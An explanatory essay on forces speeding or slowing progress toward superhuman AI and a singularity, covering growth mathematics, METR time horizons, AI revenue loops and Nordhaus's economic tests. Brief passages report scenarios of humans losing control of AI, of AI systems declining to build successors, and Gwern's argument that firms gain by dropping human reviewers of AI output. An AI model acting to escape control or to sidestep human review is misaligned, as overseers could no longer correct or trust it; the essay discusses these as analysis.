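# Drivers and Brakes on Progress Toward Superhuman AI and a Technological Singularity

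## What a singularity would be, and what counts as a driver or a brake

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which progress driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer it. Most accounts of how one might begin involve an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and each round goes faster than the last. Superhuman AI is a separate idea, meaning an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, even if it beats every grandmaster.

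The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity no longer has a finite value. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people predict AI's future, traces the idea to the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration", and he later expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word "singularity" in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam, a fellow mathematician, wrote up in 1958. The word has since taken on more meanings, and Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories. Most current uses come from Good, Vinge or Kurzweil.

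### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good was hopeful about this. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

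For Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, the central feature of a singularity was the loss of foresight. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point past which people must discard their old models of the world, "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Vinge considered four routes to superhuman intellect: AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. Without superhuman intellect, he wrote, the world would get a glut of technical riches but no singularity. He also rejected Good's hope that such a machine would be docile, arguing that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

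Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later worked at Google, places the singularity on a long historical curve. As Fisher and Severini describe his view, each technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, fast growth and then a plateau. Its successors take over and climb more steeply, and together the S-curves produce steady exponential growth, which Kurzweil calls the Law of Accelerating Returns. He extends the curve back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to the singularity, which he defines as a fusion of human and machine intelligence and expects in the mid-2040s. Vinge had named 2005 to 2030 for greater-than-human intelligence. Kurzweil's view is in some tension with Vinge's idea that the singularity ends our ability to foresee, because someone who can date the singularity and extend a smooth curve through it has not obviously lost that ability.

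### Three claims that people run together

A person who says the singularity is near may mean that AI will become superhuman, that AI progress will keep speeding up, or that people will lose control of AI or its progress. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

Superhuman AI and accelerating progress can occur separately. If a laboratory built superhuman AI, but the next comparable improvement took ten years because it needed a hundred times as many chips, progress would have slowed even though AI was superhuman. There is some evidence of the reverse, acceleration without superhuman AI. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about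 twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. The estimate is shaky because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, and METR notes that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Even if the estimate is right, it measures speed and doesn't show whether superhuman AI will follow or whether anyone will lose control.

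People could in principle keep control of AI even if progress is fast, as with Good's docile machine, but they could also lose it at any speed. Vinge argued that progress toward the singularity would continue even if every government feared it, because each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban only ensures that someone else gets it first. His argument doesn't depend on progress being fast.

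Public statements often blur these distinctions. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that people were now in the singularity and that the transition was part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That description fits Kurzweil's idea of a singularity better than Vinge's. The stronger versions also have serious defenders. Thorstad, a philosopher who argues against the singularity hypothesis, names the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a nontrivial minority of current AI researchers.

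### Exponential growth and runaway growth

Vinge's phrase "exponential runaway" combines two kinds of growth that behave very differently. Under exponential growth, a measure of AI ability that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years and more than a million after twenty. Each doubling still takes a year, however large the number gets, and the number never becomes infinite.

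Now let each doubling take half as long as the one before: a year, six months, three months. The waiting times sum to

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years.

After ten doublings, about 17 hours of the two years remain, and after twenty, about one minute. Infinitely many doublings happen before the end of the second year, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

Growth can also fall between these cases, speeding up forever without becoming infinite in a finite time. If successive doublings take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, each is quicker than the last, but the total time they take grows without limit.

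| Doublings completed | Ability | Years, if each takes one year | Years, if they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | Years, if they take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.998 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 3.60 | 1.999998 |

The runaway case follows the curve A = 2/(2 − t), where A is ability and t is time in years. Its growth rate is A²/2, whereas the rate of ordinary exponential growth is a constant times A. A true runaway therefore requires the percentage gain per year to rise in step with ability. Exponential growth also adds more progress per year as AI becomes more capable, but its percentage gain stays constant.

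METR's twofold figure for Anthropic doesn't show which column of the table applies, because a doubling time that fell once and then held steady would produce the same figure as the start of a runaway. Only a series of doubling times that keeps shrinking, and shrinks fast enough, would distinguish a runaway from a one-time drop.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) calls a version of the halving series a "speed explosion". Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and AI systems of human ability take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series is over in four years. Chalmers grants that infinite speed is physically impossible, but replies that speed and intelligence might still reach the physical limits, and that human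 brains are probably nowhere near those limits.

Growth in intelligence, as opposed to speed, needs a further assumption. Chalmers's proportionality thesis states that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in Good's argument, and it may be false. In his example, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. If the gains keep halving, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

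### Inputs, effective compute and elasticity

AI progress depends on chips, algorithms, data, researchers and money. Money helps only by paying for the others. A driver speeds up AI progress or keeps it going, usually by adding to one of these inputs. A brake limits an input or reduces how much each unit of it contributes.

Effective compute combines two of the inputs by multiplying the computing used to train a model by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. If a company trains its next model with four times as much computing, and better methods have cut the computing needed to a third, effective compute has grown twelvefold. The measure makes it possible to compare the effects of a chip shortage and a slowdown in research. But it obscures the fact that a chip shortage can also slow research, because researchers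 find better methods largely by running experiments, which need chips.

Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. If it is constant, doubling an input multiplies the result by 2 to the power of the elasticity, which is 1.41 for an elasticity of 0.5, 2 for 1, and 2.83 for 1.5. At 0.5, a laboratory that adds only researchers needs four times as many to double its output. Whether AI research could keep accelerating without growth in any outside input depends on elasticities like these.

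An elasticity can change. If a laboratory has ten times as many researchers but the same chips, the new researchers will soon be waiting for computing time. Chips are then a bottleneck, an input that limits the result however much the others grow, and the elasticity with respect to researchers drops toward zero.

### Brakes that slow, stall or cap

The measure in the earlier example doubles every year and takes ten years to reach 1,024. If a brake stretches the doubling time to two years, the measure takes twenty years. If growth stalls for three years and then resumes at its old pace, it takes thirteen. With a ceiling at 100, it never gets there. The delay from a slowdown therefore grows with the distance still to go, while the delay from a stall is just the length of the stall. A stall may be hard to tell from a ceiling while it lasts, since ability is flat in both.

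Slowing runaway growth by a constant factor delays a singularity but doesn't prevent it. If every waiting time in the halving series doubled, the singularity would move from year two to year four. To prevent it, a brake has to stop the waiting times from shrinking so fast or cap ability. A cap would also rule out superhuman AI if it were below the level of the best humans, but not if it were far above that level.

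### Two earlier lists of forces

Chalmers qualified each step of his argument with "absent defeaters". He defined a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. He kept the definition narrow because the argument would be nearly empty if anything that stops a singularity counted as a defeater.

Some of Chalmers's defeaters are motivational. People may not want to build more capable AI, someone may prevent it by legal, financial or military means, or AI systems may decline to create their successors. Other defeaters are situational, such as a global war or a shortage of energy. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely, though he doubted that prevention could last indefinitely. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed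 that the United States would not try to block such AI, because doing so would raise the chance that a foreign power built it first.

Defeaters presuppose that the capacity exists. Chalmers separately listed ways it might be missing, which he called structural obstacles: humans may already be close to the upper limit of intelligence, they may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns may diminish from one generation to the next. He also described correlation obstacles, where an ability that amplifies itself, like programming, might grow enormously without improving the abilities people care about, such as solving scientific or social problems.

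*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, 2012) lists factors closer to the working conditions of AI research. Its "speed bumps" are an end to Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), the exhaustion of easy discoveries, societal collapse, and disinclination. Its accelerators are more hardware, better algorithms, massive datasets, progress in psychology and neuroscience, faster science in general, economic incentives, and the incentive to be first.

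Hardware, algorithms and datasets are inputs, and the two incentives explain why people keep supplying them. Societal collapse could stall progress for generations, so "speed bump" is an odd name for it. The end of Moore's law would more likely slow progress, because companies could still buy more chips. Only Chalmers's structural obstacles are natural candidates for a cap on progress. Disinclination, which appears on both lists, is the hardest to classify, because whether it slows or stalls progress depends on how many of the people able to build superhuman AI share it, and for how long.

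### Measuring the speed

Telling whether any of these forces is at work requires a measure of progress. One such measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the probability of success to human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

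The time horizon measures how long tasks take human professionals, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals started each task without background, as a new employee would, so an eight-hour horizon does not cover a day's work by someone who knows the project.

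On 8 May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), gives the model's 50% horizon as at least 16 hours. Shorter horizons are uncertain too. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged suite in January, most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. But in a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that errors in the human completion times could be inflating the 50% horizons of the best models. Correcting these errors might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

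The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Part of the horizon's quick growth between 2 and 30 minutes may reflect the scale more than the models. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted far better than a hyperbola, the shape that runaway growth would take. Those data end before the period in which METR found Anthropic speeding up.

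In November 2026 METR extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The new suite has far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities still grow exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. That looks like an early case of Chalmers's correlation obstacle, with coding ability well ahead of research judgement. Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real internal tasks AI completes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of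 METR's chart predict. He attributes the gap to the benchmarks' need for tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for a model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 points in September 2026 (Epoch AI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the top score rose by about 16 points a year. Progress looks like a straight line on this index, while on METR's chart the time horizon doubles every few months. These trends are compatible because, as Chalmers pointed out, an intelligence explosion on one scale can vanish on another, such as a logarithmic one. The shape of a curve therefore means little until one knows how much ability a point or an hour represents.

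A change of pace on a single scale is more informative, but how to read it depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on the ECI has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. He concedes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

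## How customers' spending pays for stronger models

An AI company has to pay for a new model before it can sell it. The money comes from sales of its current models and from investors who expect future ones to sell. The company spends this money on chips and data to train a better model, which brings in new customers or persuades investors to put in more. If the company takes in more money than before, it has a larger budget for the next model. This cycle can continue without anyone wanting superhuman AI, as long as customers want the next product.

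The step from computing to ability is the best measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate, based on Epoch AI's research, that implies a gain of about 15 ECI points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The paper also cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year. Together, these multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 each year, which should add 16 to 18 points a year, close to the actual rise of about 16.

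By the same arithmetic, the index would have risen only about 7 points a year if companies had stopped adding compute while algorithms kept improving threefold a year. On these figures, larger computing budgets account for more than half of the progress on the index. The close match is partly luck, because compute figures for models since 2024 are uncertain and one estimate of algorithmic progress is tenfold a year.

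### Whether cheaper AI brings in more money

As chips and models improve, the price of a given piece of AI work falls. Whether AI companies then earn more depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose the price falls by 90% and the elasticity is a constant ε. Customers buy 10^ε times as much at a tenth of the old price, so their total spending changes by a factor of

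10^ε × 0.1 = 10^(ε − 1).

If the price falls to a tenth of its previous level, customers buy five times as much and spend half as much when the price elasticity of demand is 0.7, but buy twenty times as much and spend twice as much when it is 1.3.

| Elasticity | Work bought after a 90% price fall | Spending after a 90% price fall | Spending after three such falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as much | 0.50 of the original | 0.13 of the original |
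| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.3 | 20 times as much | 2.0 times the original | 7.9 times the original |

Below one, each price cut shrinks the income of the industry that made it possible, and companies have less to spend on the next model. Above one, the loop grows. (Spending is not the same as profit, but if costs fall in step with prices, the money left over for research rises and falls with spending.)

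The economist John Quiggin's blog post on Kurzweil's work, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), described the same two possibilities for computing as a whole. If computers became a thousand times better over twenty years, people might use them for mostly the same jobs at almost no cost, and computing would contribute less and less to economic growth. Alternatively, digital technology might take over one sector after another, and each would start improving at the pace of computers. This had already happened in the kinds of communications that could go digital, where technical progress rose from 4 or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990.

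An elasticity below one leads to the first outcome and an elasticity above one to the second. Only a value very close to one keeps the economy growing at its usual rate of about 3%, which is why Quiggin called it a knife-edge. He wondered whether something might hold the elasticity near one, and suggested that most problems may eventually resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvement takes exponentially more computation, though he admitted he hadn't worked this through.

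AI ability as measured by the ECI does have that shape, since each equal step in the score requires multiplying compute by the same factor. But equal steps in the score aren't necessarily equally valuable. A company may pay little for a model that drafts parts of a program and a great deal for one that delivers a finished program, so we can't infer the elasticity from the shape of the curve alone.

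Quiggin guessed that the value for computing was "a bit greater than one, but not a lot". Information technology had taken a rising share of investment, but the part of the economy it mainly drove was still small.

There is a little evidence for AI itself. *AI oversight is difficult*, an issue of the newsletter Import AI, quotes preliminary estimates that the AI sector's output was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjustment for quality. The price of a given level of ability was falling almost as fast. Growth of 2,600% means 27 times as much output. If spending tripled over the same year, the price fell by 89% and the apparent elasticity of demand is 1.5. If spending rose by only half, the price fell by 94% and the elasticity is 1.14.

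Both numbers probably overstate how much customers respond to price, because many people would have started using AI that year even if it hadn't become cheaper. The true elasticity could therefore be below one. List prices are also an unreliable measure of what customers pay for a job, because companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word. If an agent uses ten times as many tokens to finish a job, a 90% cut in the token price doesn't change the price of the job.

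### Revenue and capital spending in 2026

OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The figures for 2026 are less certain. The Business Times reported a run rate above $40 billion in mid-August, and in late September Axios cited unnamed sources for annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion. A rise of 75% in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two figures may measure different things. A run rate is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so a fast-growing company's run rate is well above its revenue over the past year.

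Anthropic's revenue run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to one unnamed source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has said that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, whereas Anthropic had planned capacity for tenfold growth (Clubic, *'It surprised us'*, 2026). AI companies' revenue typically triples each year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who mention Anthropic as an exception.

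Capital spending is much larger than these revenues. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That is more than five times the reported run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The comparison is rough because the four companies also build for other customers and for their own products, but the gap suggests they are building well ahead of sales.

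Some of the value that AI creates never reaches the companies that train it. Cunningham and colleagues cite online experiments by Brynjolfsson and others, who asked people how much they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers imply that users get far more value from chatbots than the companies collect in revenue. If a user pays $20 for something worth $100 to her, only the $20 can pay for the next model.

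### The loop as a product of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues derive from the loop a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, stop growing. They write C for AI ability, A for algorithmic efficiency and Y for output, which can be a country's GDP or one company's revenue. Output pays for training compute (T), data (D), compute for experiments (E) and compute for running AI systems that do research (K). ε(Y,C) is the elasticity of Y with respect to C, and A′ is the rate at which algorithms improve. Progress accelerates by itself when the three strengths below add up to more than one.

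| Route | Strength |
|---|---|
| Better AI improves algorithms, which make AI better | ε(A′,C) × ε(C,A) / [1 − ε(A′,A)] |
| Better AI earns money, which buys training compute and data | ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)] |
| Better AI earns money, which buys compute for research | ε(Y,C) × ε(C,A) × [ε(A′,E) + ε(A′,K)] / [1 − ε(A′,A)] |

The research loop in the top row can run without customers. The training-compute route depends on their spending but doesn't require new algorithms. If 1% more ability brings in 2% more revenue, and 1% more compute and data together add 0.6% to ability, this route has a strength of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and can keep progress accelerating by itself. In the remaining route, revenue buys chips that human or AI researchers use to look for better algorithms.

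The divisor 1 − ε(A′,A) accounts for the effect of past discoveries on new ones. If past discoveries make new ones much harder to find, ε(A′,A) is negative, so the divisor exceeds one and the term shrinks. If AI earned nothing, ε(Y,C) would be zero and only the research loop would remain.

The formula assumes that 1% more output leads companies to add 1% more chips and data each year. Standard growth models make the same assumption about ordinary capital. It is reasonable for one company that can double its order without raising the price of chips, but less safe when the whole industry doubles its orders at once and chipmakers can't keep up. If 1% more output led companies to add only 0.5% more chips and data, both money routes would be half as strong.

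Cunningham and colleagues leave the money routes out of their calibration, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Their figures still allow a rough guess at the strength of the training-compute route. If a company's revenue triples while the ECI rises by 16 points, each point corresponds to about 7% more revenue. The elasticity of ability with respect to compute is about 6.5 on the matching scale, so the route's strength is about 0.45. If revenue grew tenfold over the same 16 points, the strength would be about 0.94.

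Both figures rest on the assumption that better models caused all of the revenue growth. Marketing and habit also bring in customers, so the true strength is probably lower. The estimate also leaves out data. Even so, a strength of 0.45 would be nearly half of what the condition requires, but customers' spending could not keep progress accelerating without a contribution from research.

The strength of this route is close to zero so far for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by Yotzov and others of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. If the ECI gained 48 points in that time, the same calculation gives a strength of about 0.001.

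### When investors lose confidence

Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment, rather than revenue, finances most of what AI laboratories spend, and that the laboratories' budgets depend largely on what investors expect. This investment speeds up the loop because a company can buy chips now and pay for them with next year's revenue. But if investors lower their expectations, the loop can break even while customers are still buying.

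A laboratory that spends $50 billion a year, with $20 billion coming from customers and $30 billion from investors, would have to cut its spending by 60% if the investors stopped funding it, even if every customer stayed.

OpenAI is seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Reuters's *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). That valuation is about 20 times the uncertain $70 billion revenue figure, so investors would be paying mostly for expected growth. To raise $30 billion at this valuation, existing shareholders would give up about 2% of the company. If the valuation halved, they would give up about 4%, which OpenAI could easily bear. If it fell by 90%, they would give up 21%, and a company might well cut its next training run rather than give up that much.

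An elasticity of demand below one could cause such a loss of confidence. Usage would rise sharply and engineers would see their work succeeding, but revenue would fall short of what investors had paid for.

An investment bust would be more likely to slow or stall progress than to cap it. The chips would still exist, just as railways and telecom cables outlasted the investors who overpaid for them, and laboratories that survived could buy computing cheaply. But the yearly growth in compute would shrink or stop. By the arithmetic above, the ECI would then rise about 7 points a year instead of about 16, and probably even less, since a shortage of chips also slows research. The four large technology companies are less exposed than the laboratories because their other businesses make big profits, though their shareholders can also lose patience.

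### Whether spending can outrun the economy

Spending on AI cannot grow faster than the economy forever, even if investors remain confident. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, equates $100 billion with a third of one percent of US GDP, which puts GDP at about $30 trillion. The $725 billion that the four companies planned for 2026 is about 2.4% of that. If their spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would exceed today's US GDP by 2033. Growth will slow long before then, and once AI's share of the economy stops rising, computing budgets can grow only as fast as GDP. Falling chip prices would still let each dollar buy more computing.

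The loop could escape this limit if AI made GDP itself grow much faster. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such growth in US data and considered two routes to it, one through what people buy and one through how firms produce.

#### The demand side and Baumol's cost disease

The demand-side route starts from an effect observed by the economist William Baumol, known as Baumol's cost disease. An economy might spend half its money on information and half on handicrafts. Suppose information then becomes ten times cheaper to produce and its price falls by 90%, while handicrafts don't change. If people don't readily substitute one for the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, information's share of spending drops from 50% to 24%. After another tenfold improvement, it drops to 9%. Most of the money now goes to handicrafts,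 and the growth rate of the whole economy falls toward that of its slowest-growing sector.

When the elasticity is above one, spending instead shifts toward the fast-improving sector and overall growth rises, which Nordhaus calls growth euphoria. This shift can be very slow. In the 2015 version of Nordhaus's paper, an elasticity of 1.25 and a productivity gap of 10% a year raise computers' share of spending from 2% to 2.6% in a decade, which is close to what happened after 2000. With the same elasticity and productivity gap, the share would take about 155 years to reach half.

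Growth on this route also can't exceed the growth of the information sector. The 2015 version counted demand as a possible source of a singularity, but in the 2017 revision Nordhaus said it could not produce one.

US consumption data since 1929 point mildly toward the disease. Nordhaus found that goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1% a year. Information technology as a group gained share as its prices fell, but its separate categories showed no consistent pattern of elastic demand. Jones similarly notes, using more recent data, that computers are everywhere, yet income from information technology is still only a few percent of the value the US economy adds, because rapid price declines offset the growth in use.

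#### The supply side and Nordhaus's tests

The supply-side route runs through production. If firms can easily replace labour with computers and software, meaning an elasticity of substitution above one, this "information capital" does more and more of the work. In the end output is roughly proportional to the amount of capital multiplied by its quality, and part of that output goes into making more capital. The growth rate of output approaches

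h + s × (Y/K),

where h is the yearly improvement in the quality of capital, s is the share of output that people invest, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Because Y/K itself grows at the rate h, growth keeps speeding up. If investment adds 5% to the capital stock in one year and h is 10%, it adds about 10% seven years later and 20% after fourteen. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and a constant labour force, growth takes off after about 70 years.

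Nordhaus uses "singularity" to mean the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. This is not a singularity in the mathematical sense, because output is still finite at every date. He applied six tests, using US data up to about 2015.

| Test | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Can capital easily replace labour? | Elasticity near one, too uncertain to tell on which side | Ambiguous |
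| Is productivity growth rising? | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80% only around 2100 |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | The ratio fell slowly, then levelled off | Negative |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, slowly | Positive, but more than a century away |
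| Are measurement errors hiding faster growth? | No broad speed-up in industries outside information technology | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In an online discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity and thought that such economic arguments would put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%. But the commenter objected that he relied on fairly little short-term data and on strong assumptions about how technology changes the economy.

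The objection is strongest against the two dates. Nordhaus obtained them by extending slow trends from a period when computers could replace only some kinds of labour. If AI learned to do most of the rest, the elasticity of substitution could jump, which the trend from 2000 to 2015 would not have predicted. The tests are better evidence about the past, and they show that decades of rapid progress in computing had not sped up US economic growth by 2015.

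#### Weak links

Jones explains this record by "weak links". Production takes many tasks that depend on one another, and any of them can become a bottleneck. His example is the failed rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) expresses this idea by assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, which is also the condition for Baumol's disease. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines and the internet. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing.

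The effect can be calculated. Suppose AI makes a set of inputs unlimited, that they account for a share s of the economy, and that everything else stays fixed. If σ is the elasticity of substitution, output rises by a factor of

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. (The blog's author is the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article.) An elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between cognitive labour and the other inputs reproduces that figure. At 0.5, GDP would double, and at 0.8 it would be 16 times as large. The result depends heavily on how easily cognitive labour can replace the other inputs, which nobody has measured for an economy with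 unlimited cognitive labour.

In Jones's simulations, growth eventually explodes despite weak links if every task can be automated, because AI helps to produce ideas that make further automation possible. This happens slowly, since the large gains arrive only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Until then, AI companies cannot rely on a much larger economy to pay for their chips, so they have to win a growing share of what people and firms already spend.

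## Competition to make and use better software

AI companies win a larger share of spending partly because their customers compete with one another. A firm whose software is worse than its rivals' may lose business to them, so it buys better tools even if it was content with the old ones. Competition among AI companies also pushes them to build better models, since many customers can switch to whichever model does the job best.

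### Firms that use software

Suppose two firms sell similar products, and an AI tool that costs $1 million a year lets either of them take $3 million of profit from the other. If only one firm buys the tool, it gains $2 million and its rival loses $3 million. If both buy it, neither takes anything from the other and each is $1 million poorer. Each firm does better by buying whatever the other does, so both buy, and the AI company collects $2 million. When a better tool comes out, they face the same choice again. (If better software also attracts new customers, both firms can come out ahead.)

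Managers may act on what they think their rivals will gain from AI before anyone has measured the gain. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that Shopify made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. The evidence on whether AI makes programmers faster was mixed. In controlled experiments, programmers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56% faster with AI, but in the largest field study of experienced open-source developers, participants were 19% slower with it.

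He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told the engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally check before someone merges it into the main code. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025.

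To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept rising with use, and their main estimate of the total gain is 46%. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because developers chose when to start using AI. Two estimators that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant by the usual test.

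The company's spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose much faster than its output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer rose from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Each pull request therefore cost more than ten times as much in AI fees. He and colleagues regard the company as a near-ideal case because it had many new projects and didn't limit AI use, and they treat their results as an upper bound. Still, the case shows how a target for output can increase an AI company's revenue well before anyone knows what the extra output is worth.

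### From advice to action

Competition may also favour a particular kind of AI. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but leaves the driving to a person. He called this kind of AI a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would make the same calculation and then carry out the plan. Karnofsky thought a tool could be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

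The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that tools will lose to agents, partly because people are slow. If a human accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed. Similarly, suppose a programming change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls from ten hours to three, and review takes two-thirds of that time. The better the AI gets at writing, the more a firm gains by dropping the reviewer, perhaps even if the AI makes more mistakes than a person would.

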